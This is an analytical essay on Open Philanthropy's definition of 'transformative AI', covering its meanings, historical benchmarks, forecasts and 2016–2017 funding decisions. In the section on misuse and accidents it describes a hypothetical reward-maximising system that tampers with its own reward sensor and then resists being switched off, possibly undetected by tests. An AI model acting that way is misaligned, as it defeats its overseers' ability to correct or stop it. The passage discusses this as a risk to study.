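| **Surveillance.** Thirty governments use AI to watch all their citizens. Organised opposition disappears there, while incomes and health go on improving. | Disputed | The same verdict |

The banned workers meet Definition #2 because they have the necessary abilities at the necessary price, but they fail Definition #1 because little has changed. Someone forecasting technical progress would say the milestone has been reached, even though a historian would see no transition.

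The expensive workers would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition, which has no cost limit. They fail the work description only because they cost too much, but they could still count as transformative if somebody used them for research. If a human worker costs $50,000 a year, the AI costs $5 million, so a thousand AI physicists would cost $5 billion a year, which a large government could afford. If those physicists could develop a world-changing technology unaided, they would fit the research description, which also has no cost limit, and would very likely meet Definition #1 too.

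The chemist is the most awkward case for Karnofsky. It clearly meets Definition #1, but on a strict reading it fails the research description, because it needs people to run the experiments, and the work description, because it can do only one kind of job. It also fails the description of AI-based technologies, because the new materials contain no AI. Yet it closely resembles an example Karnofsky gave of what he wanted to include. In that example, AI analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, though he did not specify who would carry them out, and technological progress speeds up as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

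A reader could bring the chemist under Definition #2 by treating laboratory work as a function of technicians rather than scientists, or by giving the AI a robotic laboratory. Either way, the new materials would still have to transform the world. If a century of chemistry produced only better paints and cheaper plastics, the case would fail both definitions, even though the AI had greatly accelerated a whole science.

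The assistants also depend on people and never work unaided, so they can't meet the work description. They still qualify, because they are an AI-based technology that is itself the main driver of the transition. The description of AI-based technologies therefore covers AI that changes the economy directly with human help, but not AI that helps people invent something else. Karnofsky gave no reason for treating the two differently, and may not have noticed that he did.

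The two definitions agree on the surveillance case, because the only description it could fit already includes a transition of the required size. Under both, the case depends on whether the loss of political freedom in thirty countries is comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave a leap in surveillance as a possible example of transformative AI, but thought it would depend on how events played out. If the governments fell within a generation, most people would probably say the loss was not comparable. If AI allowed them to last for centuries and spread to the rest of the world, the loss might well be comparable.

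### The "fourth industrial revolution"

In the experience of Open Philanthropy's staff, most people who encountered the definition still misunderstood it three years after Karnofsky's post. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) thought part of the reason was that many writers were predicting that AI and other new technologies would bring about a "fourth industrial revolution". Readers who knew that phrase took the definition to mean the same thing, but the phrase usually refers to a much smaller change than Karnofsky had in mind.

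The difference comes from how people count industrial revolutions. In the usual numbering, the first began in Britain with steam power and factories. The second brought steel, electricity and the internal combustion engine in the late nineteenth century, and the third brought computers. A fourth in this series might be about as important as the third, but Muehlhauser meant a change at least as large as everything that followed from the first.

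People were also using "transformative" loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on how AI was already transforming finance, and a White House statement that it was "quickly transforming American life". Researchers had given "transformative AI" other meanings. Allan Dafoe had applied it to AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Michael Horowitz had used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, whereas Karnofsky would have included most superintelligent systems.

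Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to solve the problem by dividing the term into three levels. "Narrowly transformative AI" could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They thought wider use of existing surveillance technology might reach this level, but that its effects could be much broader if it made authoritarian rule hard to overthrow. "Transformative AI" could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative AI" could cause change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

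These levels make it easier to discuss changes of different sizes, but they also change what "transformative AI" means. Karnofsky's transformative AI is called radically transformative AI in this scheme, while "transformative AI" refers to AI with an impact more like that of electricity. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2040" could therefore be about either, and a reader has to find out which definition the forecaster used.

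### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser's own remedy was a chart he had made in 2017 for *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a long study that grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy but was published as a personal project. He looked for measures of human welfare and power with scholarly estimates covering thousands of years, and found six that he could plot from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE.

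| Measure | Before about 1800 | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | About 25 to 30 years | About 36 years above the pre-industrial peak |
| World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars | About $90 to $200 | $6,539 |
| Share of people not in extreme poverty | Very small | A large majority |
| Energy captured per person per day | Rose very slowly | Many times higher |
| War-making capacity, on a scale of 0 to 250 | Under 0.2 before 1600 | 250 for the leading Western power |
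| Share of people living in a democracy | Under 1% | A large share |

Energy capture includes food, fuel and raw materials. The historian Ian Morris, who estimated it, regarded it as the foundation of what a society can do. Muehlhauser was studying welfare, but he included Morris's estimates of war-making capacity as a rough indicator of technology in general, since a society that can send bombs round the world in hours can also send people and goods.

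All six lines are almost flat for some 2,800 years, then turn sharply upwards between about 1800 and 1880. Average life expectancy, for example, may have varied by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, less than a seventh of the later gain. Muehlhauser added famous events to the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars, and none of them produced a comparable bend. He estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, but he could detect no lasting change in the measures as a result.

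One of Karnofsky's examples was that AI might cause a speed-up in science comparable to the Scientific Revolution. On Muehlhauser's measures in the chart, the Scientific Revolution made little immediate difference to how people lived, so AI that repeated it would count as transformative only if its discoveries later had much larger effects.

Muehlhauser found no fall in welfare on the same scale, but he thought one was possible. The First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed about 4.1% of humanity without stopping the general improvement. He guessed, somewhat arbitrarily, that he would begin to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if a catastrophe killed about 15% of humanity, roughly four times that share. A worldwide authoritarian government might have a similar effect with far fewer deaths. If AI caused either outcome, it would be transformative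 in Karnofsky's sense.

The evidence is weaker than the smooth lines suggest. Muehlhauser drew slowly rising lines for life expectancy and poverty before the nineteenth century to represent what historians generally believe. His source on democracy began in 1800, so he put all earlier years at zero. Morris's two measures cover only the most developed parts of the West and the East. Muehlhauser could find no long-run data on happiness or on trust and community, so the chart leaves out much of what people care about.

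Income can also be a misleading guide to welfare. According to an article on the London School of Economics website (LSE 2022), a broader measure of welfare in England improved by about a fifth less than GDP per person between 1760 and 1850. An error of that size would matter a great deal in a study of English workers but hardly at all in Muehlhauser's comparison, where world income in 2000 was more than thirty times its highest pre-industrial level.

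The sharp change during the industrial revolution was still visible when Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted GDP and war-making capacity on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same space. A linear scale could have exaggerated the change by hiding early growth, because a doubling from $100 to $200 takes up almost no space beside a rise to $6,539.

A harder problem is deciding which changes count as the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser contrasted the transition after the first industrial revolution with the smaller changes of the second and third. But by his own figures, world GDP per person was only $300 in 1850 and $679 in 1900. More than 90% of the rise between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900, as electricity, engines and later computers spread. The first industrial revolution may have made these technologies possible, but the chart doesn't show its effects separately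 from theirs. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that it was the main cause of the bend in the chart, and acknowledged that this might well be wrong.

The standard for AI depends heavily on what counts as the industrial revolution. It raised average world income by perhaps half if it ended around 1850, but more than thirtyfold if it includes everything that followed up to 2000. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose to include the wider change and the continuing growth that came with it. Muehlhauser evidently intended something similar, since he wanted to show how extremely large the change would have to be.

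The chart doesn't help with the other standard, the agricultural revolution, because most of that revolution took place before recorded history. Even with earlier records, measures of welfare might not have shown a great advance if Karnofsky was right that farming made life worse. The growth of settled societies would be better evidence of the revolution's size.

### The date of the system and the date of its effects

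The long delay between steam power and its full effects raises a question about when transformative AI would arrive, which Muehlhauser addressed in a footnote. He and his colleagues thought there was a decent chance that, within the next few decades, developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though they did not necessarily expect the impact itself by then. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been practically certain, though most were still to come.

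People at the time had great difficulty seeing this. DeLong (2023) points out in *The Hinge of Human History* that the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill still held in 1871, 159 years after Thomas Newcomen invented his steam engine in 1712, that mechanical inventions had not begun to produce great changes in human destiny. If Mill had applied a version of Definition #1 to steam power, he would probably have concluded that the transition had not happened, even though on Muehlhauser's reading it had by then been unavoidable for sixty years.

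Transformative AI could therefore be dated either to when the decisive systems exist or to when their effects have become large enough. Definition #1, read strictly, can't be met before the effects arrive, but the work description in Definition #2 can be met as soon as the systems can do the jobs at the right price. In another footnote, Muehlhauser restated Karnofsky's forecast as a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI "will be developed by 2036", which most naturally refers to the systems.

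Two people could agree completely about the technology and still give very different forecasts of "transformative AI by 2036". Suppose the chance that the decisive system exists rises by half a percentage point a year from zero in 2016, reaching 10% in 2036, and that the effects always follow ten years later. The chance that the effects have arrived by 2036 is then the chance that the system existed by 2026, which is only 5%. With a delay of twenty years, it is zero.

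The research description complicates matters further because it depends on which technology "ultimately" gets the credit for the transition. Suppose that AI capable of developing fusion unaided exists in 2035, reactors spread during the 2050s, and historians do not agree on the reactors' importance until 2080. The AI would have met the description from 2035, but nobody could have been sure of that before 2080.

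Some later definitions avoid this wait by requiring only that the effects be possible. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe defined transformative AI by long-term impacts that "may be" as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote of AI with the "potential" to change society, because nobody can be certain of the effects beforehand. Under these definitions, a system can qualify as soon as it exists, but people can disagree about its potential indefinitely.

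Muehlhauser's idea of locking in is more demanding than potential, since it means the transition is more or less bound to follow. It is also very hard to verify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the necessary will, knowledge and resources, but they apply this test only to changes that have already happened. In 1810 most effects of industrialisation were still in the future, so their test could not have confirmed Muehlhauser's claim.

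If every government could enforce its ban on the machine workers indefinitely, the transition might never come. If one country was about to lift its ban and competition would force the others to follow, the transition might already be inevitable, even though daily life had not changed. The machines would be the same in both cases, so anyone dating the milestone by when the transition became inevitable would have to study the governments.

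## How the definition was used to set a funding priority

In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and he used this estimate to decide how much of his staff's time AI should get. He thought the only defensible position on the date was very high uncertainty. In his companion post on the case for funding work on AI, he wrote that transformative AI might quite plausibly be more than a century away.

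### What the two estimates mean

Karnofsky held with "moderate robustness" that the probability was at least 10%, and with "high robustness" that it was at least 1%. He meant that he was fairly confident that people who investigated the question as thoroughly as possible would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that they would arrive at 1% or more.

A coin shows how robustness differs from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance, but only the newcomer should expect to revise that figure after watching a few hundred tosses.

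Karnofsky's 10% and 1% figures are compatible. Suppose he had thought there was a 75% chance that the ideal investigation would produce an estimate of 15%, and a 25% chance that it would produce 3%. His own estimate should then have been 12% (0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 3%). He would have been fairly confident that the investigation's estimate would be at least 10%, and sure that it would be at least 1%. A reader who distrusts much of his evidence can use the 1% figure and check whether the case for funding still holds.

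Karnofsky considered a twenty-year timeline urgent because research fields grow slowly. A doctoral student who began work on AI safety in 2017 might finish in 2022 and be supervising her own students by 2030. A funder who wanted those students ready by 2036 would have needed to start almost immediately. Karnofsky would have kept AI as a focus area even without this forecast, so the forecast affected only how highly he ranked it.

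In a talk the next year, Dewey restated the forecast as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, so that Open Philanthropy would not always be predicting something twenty years away. In 2021, Karnofsky still put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

### Expert forecasts of a stricter milestone

Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 survey was the best published evidence Karnofsky had. They asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when HLMI would arrive, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Muehlhauser considered it the only survey whose participants were mostly AI scientists, were not largely enthusiasts, and were chosen by an objective rule.

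| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers were spread, and here it is very large. Some very late dates make each mean much later than the median.

The 10% date falls within twenty years of 2016 whether one uses the medians or the means. The medians would support a higher figure than Karnofsky's. A straight line from 10% in 2024 to 50% in 2050 gives about 28% in 2036, while the same calculation with the means gives about 12%.

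These figures are for HLMI, but Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI. He could still use them as a lower bound, because if every case of HLMI is also a case of transformative AI, then transformative AI is at least as likely as HLMI.

Karnofsky claimed only that transformative AI was *mostly* the less restrictive term, because a system could count as HLMI but cost too much to qualify as transformative. With H for HLMI and T for transformative AI, the exact rule is

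P(T) ≥ P(H) − P(H and not T).

Suppose high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 12% chance of arriving by 2036, and a one-in-six chance of being too expensive to count as transformative if it does. The chance of transformative AI by then is at least 12% − 2%, or 10%. Including narrower systems that could transform the world without being HLMI would raise this estimate. Including the possibility of a war or depression that stopped research would lower it, because Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to disregard such disruptions.

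Karnofsky had serious doubts about the answers. He suspected that most respondents had given them off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. People who work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it, which would make their dates too early. They may also have extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the money then entering the field, such as the $500 million Google paid for the AI company DeepMind and the $1 billion OpenAI's funders had committed to it, which would make their dates too late. Another concern was that many of those asked had not replied. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 randomly chosen non-respondents again, and the two who answered gave earlier dates than the average. Muehlhauser considered this only slight evidence that the survey had not missed the sceptics.

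Some prominent researchers thought advanced AI was very far off. Andrew Ng had compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that Ng might be right about some kinds of AI but found no systematic argument for Ng's view. He also preferred surveys to brief public remarks as evidence.

Another reason for caution was that AI researchers had been wrong before. Muehlhauser read the history as showing that hopes for AI were highest from 1956 to about 1973. Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the forecasts of that time. He found little sign of similar overconfidence about human-level AI since then, so he discounted researchers' views somewhat but not heavily.

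### Computers as powerful as the brain

Other forecasters had estimated how much computation the human brain does, then tried to predict, from the falling price of computing, when a computer with that much processing power would become affordable.

Muehlhauser collected several of these forecasts. Computing power equal to a brain's already cost only about $3 an hour, according to a method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. The research group AI Impacts, using other assumptions, calculated that sometime between 2027 and 2055 an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour. Another estimate ran from 2042 to 2087.

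The dates vary so much partly because nobody knew how much computation the brain does, and published estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. If the price of computing halves every two years, a thousandfold error in these estimates moves the date by about twenty years, the length of Karnofsky's whole forecast period.

Even a correct hardware forecast would not establish when AI would arrive. Muehlhauser noted that computers had probably matched the honeybee's brain for a long time, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could fend for itself outside a laboratory and find its own energy. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. The hardware forecasts agreed fairly well with the surveys, but he gave this agreement little weight too, because many of the experts surveyed probably already knew about the forecasts.

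Karnofsky concluded only that computers might already have enough processing power, and that they had a reasonable chance of getting it within twenty years. If the trends had clearly put such computers several decades away, he would have thought about the question quite differently.

### The "core open problems"

Karnofsky relied much more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career AI researchers who were close friends of his. They were drawing up a list of "core open problems" in AI, meaning important kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy invited three other early-career researchers to a meeting at its offices, and all six then worked on the list together. As of May 2016, they had not decided whether to publish it.

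Much depended on whether AI needed many specialised discoveries or a few general ones. Reading scientific papers, choosing a good question and designing an experiment seem very different. If each needs its own algorithm, building an AI that can do science will require a long series of separate breakthroughs. But if one method of learning can handle all three with small changes, improving that method will help with all of them. Karnofsky thought that existing knowledge of AI and the brain was compatible with either possibility.

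Recent progress in deep learning, a general method for fitting very complex models to data, had given Karnofsky some evidence for the second view. In a yearly image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Deep learning had also improved speech recognition and helped the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Another system, without being specially adjusted for each game, had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people. Karnofsky saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough to produce transformative AI.

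The work on the list supported this. The number of problems was not clearly large, and many might have overlapping solutions. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some slowed by long experiments and regulation. When he combined the views of the people who had worked on the list, the result was a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years.

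The 10% estimate rests mainly on these discussions. Karnofsky did not think the surveys and hardware trends could justify it on their own. However, the list of obstacles may be short only because nobody has got far enough to discover the rest. Karnofsky accepted that the six might have missed many problems, and that a known one, such as getting machines to learn from unlabelled data, could slow progress dramatically.

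### Ten times and a hundred times

To compare AI with other causes on importance, Open Philanthropy had to weigh the size of the stakes against the chance that they would arise. Let V be what is at stake in transformative AI, p the probability that it arrives in time, and C the stakes of another cause that is certain to matter. The two causes are equally important when

p × V = C, or V = C ÷ p.

At a probability of 10%, V has to be ten times C. At 1%, it has to be a hundred times C.

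Karnofsky made the comparison in words, judging that the stakes of transformative AI were so far above those of his American policy causes that they more than made up for a "10% chance". For example, if one of his most ambitious policy successes was certain to happen and worth $200 billion a year, AI would have to be worth $2 trillion a year to match it at a 10% chance, or $20 trillion at 1%. World output in 2016 was about four times that $20 trillion, and a change as large as the industrial revolution would be worth far more than $20 trillion a year.

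Because he defined the milestone by its consequences, he had set the size of V in advance and mainly had to estimate p. If he had used HLMI instead, he would also have had to estimate how much its arrival would change the world.

The policy successes were not certain either, so the factors of ten and a hundred are too high for the choice he faced. Compared with a reform that had a 20% chance of success, the stakes of AI would have to be only twice as large if transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving, and twenty times as large if it had a 1% chance.

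A funder can't take credit for the whole transition to transformative AI, because most of it would happen anyway. Karnofsky expected AI progress to be good for the world overall, and he hoped to affect how well it went. The value of a funder's grants therefore depends on how much better a good transition would be than a bad one, and on how much of that gap the grants can close.

Suppose the gap is worth $50 trillion a year, and a programme of grants would close a thousandth of it. The expected benefit is then $5 billion a year if the probability is 10%, but only $500 million if it is 1%. A programme with a 1% chance of winning a $200 billion policy reform has an expected benefit of $2 billion a year, which is less than the AI programme's at 10% but more than its at 1%. AI could thus easily be important enough at 1% and still not deserve more staff time than anything else.

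Karnofsky also compared AI with other developments that might transform the world, including very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and the ability to redesign the human body. He had not investigated them all properly, but he doubted that most were much more likely than transformative AI over the next twenty years. Pandemics were the main exception, and Open Philanthropy already worked on them. He thought that unexpectedly fast progress in AI might speed up several of the others.

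### The charge of Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises an enormous reward in return. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. Anyone who decides by multiplying the probability of a reward by its size seems bound to pay. Karnofsky had criticized earlier appeals to fund work on AI risk by comparing them to Pascal's mugging, and now he had to explain why his own argument was different.

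He still held that "I can't prove the probability is very low" was no reason to call it fairly high. But he said he had investigated the question, and would have given a much lower probability if the list of core problems had been longer and more varied, or if the researchers who wrote it had been more pessimistic.

He also thought 10% was large enough to tell apart from smaller probabilities. He gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, and the same figure to a highly effective drug that worked against many kinds of cancer. Without the investigation, he wrote, these might have looked about as likely as transformative AI. He expected that bringing his estimate below 10% would take at least six to twelve months of further work.

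This is a good answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging, because Karnofsky's argument could have failed if the evidence had been different, while a mugger's argument works just as well whatever the evidence is. His additional claim that he could find no solid justification for a figure *below* 10% is weaker. By his own account there was no solid basis for any estimate, and a critic could say the same about figures above 10%. The judgement of the researchers he consulted supports his figure over, say, 3%.

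### Evidence from friends

Much of that judgement came from three friends and a series of private conversations. Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were not a representative sample of researchers and that it was risky to rely on them too heavily. But he said he knew of no other discussions as detailed as theirs, and argued that it would be a mistake to discard good information just because it came from friends.

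To check his view, Karnofsky and his colleagues held 25 conversations with researchers outside their circle, making a special effort to find critics. About three-quarters were with senior researchers at private laboratories or tenure-track academics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive. But most had not thought much about the risks, and a few well-known researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky still listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

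Karnofsky did not expect other people to be convinced. A reader could check his use of the surveys, but he thought that anyone who wanted to judge the core problems would have to become an expert or find technical advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his. Open Philanthropy could act on such a judgement because it had deliberately given major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers (Karnofsky, 2016, *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*). This may be a reasonable way to run a private foundation, but it gives a government or another funder little reason to adopt the 10% figure. The six people had also developed their views together, so those views should count for less than if they had reached them separately.

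### Several ways to reach 10%

Because AI needs to fit only one of the three descriptions in Definition #2, 10% is easier to reach. Suppose there are three routes to transformative AI, with chances of 4%, 4% and 3%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.97,

or about 10.6%, although no single route is likelier than 4%. Karnofsky did not treat this as an objection. He said openly that the large number of possible paths was important to his forecast.

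His own evidence makes the effect smaller than it looks. If a few general breakthroughs would open all three routes, the routes will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where the less likely routes succeed only when the likeliest one does, the total chance is still the likeliest route's 4%. The discussions of core problems were also mostly about AI that could match people in a very large number of domains, so his 10% probably came more from broadly capable systems than from the narrower ones he also wanted to include.

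### Misuse and accidents

Karnofsky divided the most serious dangers of transformative AI into misuse risks and accident risks. The funder could not have worked out what to guard against from a forecast alone, even a perfectly reliable one.

Misuse means that somebody, such as a terrorist or an authoritarian ruler, deliberately uses AI, or a technology developed with its help, to do great harm. Karnofsky considered the potential damage "nearly limitless" if AI sped up the development of a sufficiently powerful technology.

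In an accident, the AI does harm that nobody intended. Its designers may have specified a goal that differs from what they want, or the AI may fail to detect that its circumstances have changed. Karnofsky gave the example of a system that learns by trying to maximise a reward signal, as DeepMind's Atari player did with the score. A much more capable system might discover that it could alter its own reward sensor to always report the maximum, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off. This would be a correct solution to the problem its designers had set. Tests might not reveal the danger, because the system might find this strategy only after it had become very sophisticated and gained access to a great deal of information about the real world.

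Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was highly likely overall, partly because people would try to prevent it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI, a 50% chance that it will be of a kind that could cause such an accident, and a 10% chance that the accident then happens. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%. For its expected harm to equal that of a certain danger, the accident would have to be two hundred times as bad. It might well be that bad if it could end civilisation, but the 10% forecast of transformative AI is not enough to establish this.

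Karnofsky preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, so he mainly wanted more people with technical training to think about the risks, whatever form AI took. He also thought research on accidents could help against misuse. If researchers found that accidents were easy to prevent, people could focus on misuse, and if they found that accidents were hard to prevent, the research would be all the more valuable.

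He gave lower priority to job losses from automation, partly because he expected them to do less extreme damage. Transformative AI might lead to all of these dangers, so he ranked them according to his views about each one.

### What changed in 2016 and 2017

In its plans for 2016, Open Philanthropy warned that giving AI so much of Karnofsky's and Beckstead's time would have "major opportunity costs". Both were generalists, and they would have less time to choose new causes or improve the organisation's cost-effectiveness estimates. A year later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that the staff had not needed to cut or suspend any other top-priority work. They had spent less time than planned on some lower priorities, including cost-effectiveness estimates, but AI may not have been the main reason, because they had also spent a good deal of time separating Open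 Philanthropy from GiveWell.

The staff kept AI as a priority after the first year. Dewey said it still looked highly neglected and that explaining the problems to AI researchers had been easier than expected.

Funding grew more unevenly. Before 2016, Open Philanthropy had made one substantial grant on AI risk, of $1.2 million. The table compares its four main causes in 2016 and 2017. The 2016 figures come from Karnofsky, and the 2017 figures come from his *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*.

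| Cause | Grants recommended in 2016 | Grants recommended in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | About $11 million | About $40 million |
| Biosecurity | A little over $21 million | About $15 million |
| Criminal justice reform | About $20 million | About $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | About $15 million | About $20 million |

In 2016 AI had the largest claim on senior staff time but received the least money of the four causes. Karnofsky had expected something like this, since the first year's aim was to prepare for later grants. In 2017 AI received the most money, but $30 million of it was a single grant to OpenAI. The rest came to about $10 million, roughly the same as in 2016.

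In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*, the staff had found it hard to judge the technical quality of the institute's research and worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended. In October 2017 they recommended $3.75 million over three years.

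Most of the 2016 money went towards preventing accidents. Karnofsky listed $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, and $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Together with the grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, these made up about three-quarters of the year's total. About $2 million more went to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which also studied strategy.

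The staff gave priority to preventing accidents because they knew better how to spend money on that than on preventing misuse. Academic departments already had professors and doctoral students with the right skills. The staff had not concluded that accidents were the greater danger. By 2017 Dewey was grouping misuse with arms races and pre-emptive conflict as "strategic risks". He said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build a field to study them, and he could find no academic discipline that already had people with the necessary mix of knowledge.

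Dewey also said that a major test the staff now applied to their AI work was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about twenty years. The priority, though, was based on a forecast of transformative AI, which need not be AGI. Dewey may have been speaking loosely, but if applied strictly, his test would favour work on very general systems over work on narrower ones that could also transform the world.

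## How forecasters turned the definition into something they could date

Karnofsky's definition described the kind of event to look for but gave forecasters nothing to measure. A forecaster can estimate when the world's population will reach ten billion by extending a trend that demographers already follow, but nobody keeps a comparable record of AI's effect on world history. To estimate when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster first has to replace it with something measurable that has a trend to extend.

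Ajeya Cotra turned the definition into something forecasters could date, working for Open Philanthropy mostly between May 2019 and July 2020. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she replaced an effect on history with a rate of economic growth, then with a single AI model, and finally with a sum of money. She asked readers not to spread the report's charts on social media.

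In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy's staff mainly wanted to know whether there was a convincing case that the probability of transformative AI arriving within ten to twenty years was in the tens of percent. They were already acting on Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036, but a public argument might persuade others too. It would also let them make more specific grants, since they could guess which institutions would build the technology and roughly what designs they would use.

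Cotra said that if transformative AI had looked forty to eighty years away, Open Philanthropy would have talked much less about AI. It would have cared more about slow work, such as programmes for high school students or broad education in careful reasoning, and would have tried to reach people whose children might become AI researchers.

### From world history to economic growth

Cotra began by restating transformative AI as software, either one program or a collection of them, whose impact on the world's trajectory is at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Her version left out the agricultural revolution, for which hardly any figures survive. It also left out the three descriptions in Karnofsky's longer definition, which contained his only account of what the AI would have to be able to do.

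Cotra replaced "impact on the world's trajectory" with a tenfold rise in the economic growth rate, because the phrase was as vague as the wording Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had complained about. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the report, she said that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1% after it. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so the same acceleration would bring growth to 20–30%.

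These rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before the Industrial Revolution) | 693 | 101 |
| 1% (after it) | 70 | 110 |
| 3% (recent) | 23 | 134 |
| 20% (transformative AI, low end) | 3.8 | 619 |
| 30% (transformative AI, high end) | 2.6 | 1,379 |

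If an economy grew 30% a year, it would be 23 times as large when a child left school at eighteen as when the child started at six, compared with less than one and a half times at 3% growth.

The growth standard has the advantage of excluding software that already existed. By one estimate, the world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Those totals correspond to growth of about 1.4% and 4.3% a year, a threefold difference that falls well short of Cotra's tenfold. If the standard were total growth instead, the computer age would already have surpassed the Industrial Revolution, and some of that growth could be credited to software.

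However, the historical acceleration appears more gradual than a jump from 0.1% to 1%. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked up population figures, which are a rough guide to economic growth before industrialization. The British population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. If growth had been speeding up for centuries, the "tenfold" figure reflects the choice of dates as well as the effect of industrialization.

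More seriously, many of the outcomes Open Philanthropy feared would not raise growth at all. Human extinction would end economic growth, and a lasting dictatorship could leave output rising by 2% a year. The essay's main argument is that AI could put the future beyond human control before it noticeably affected world output. Cotra acknowledged in a footnote that AI could be transformative without affecting GDP in this way, so she was using growth as a marker of how large the change would be.

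Cotra's growth standard required only that the AI be capable of raising growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable to do so. She therefore did not have to forecast laws, strikes or the habits of managers. Machines with that capability would count as transformative even if every government banned them, which is not true under Karnofsky's one-sentence definition. Cotra still described transformative AI by its effects, but she was estimating when AI could have those effects, which is much closer to dating a capability.

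### One model, many copies

Because a growth rate doesn't specify what anyone has to build, Cotra imagined a transformative model, a single trained AI model that would cause the acceleration if people ran many copies of it. She compared it to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, "but replicated everywhere, used everywhere". The model would be general enough to automate a wide variety of tasks without necessarily being AGI. If someone released it into the economy of the day, world output would double within a couple of years and growth would keep accelerating.

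To judge how capable the model would have to be, she pictured a "virtual human", a program that could do anything a remote worker could, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought such a program would be enough to transform the economy, but that one far less capable in many respects would not. The real model might be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

Karnofsky had tried to avoid comparing AI with people, but Cotra brought the comparison back as part of her forecasting method. She needed it because people were the only working example of general intelligence whose size she could estimate. She wanted a concrete target for her forecast, and told Filan that the original definition was useful for communicating what the staff cared about, but that they had more specific pictures in mind when they worked on strategy.

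This step leaves out the variety of routes that had made the definition attractive in 2016. For example, several specialised models might bring about the change together before anyone could train a single model able to do it alone. Cotra listed this as a reason the true date could be earlier than her forecast.

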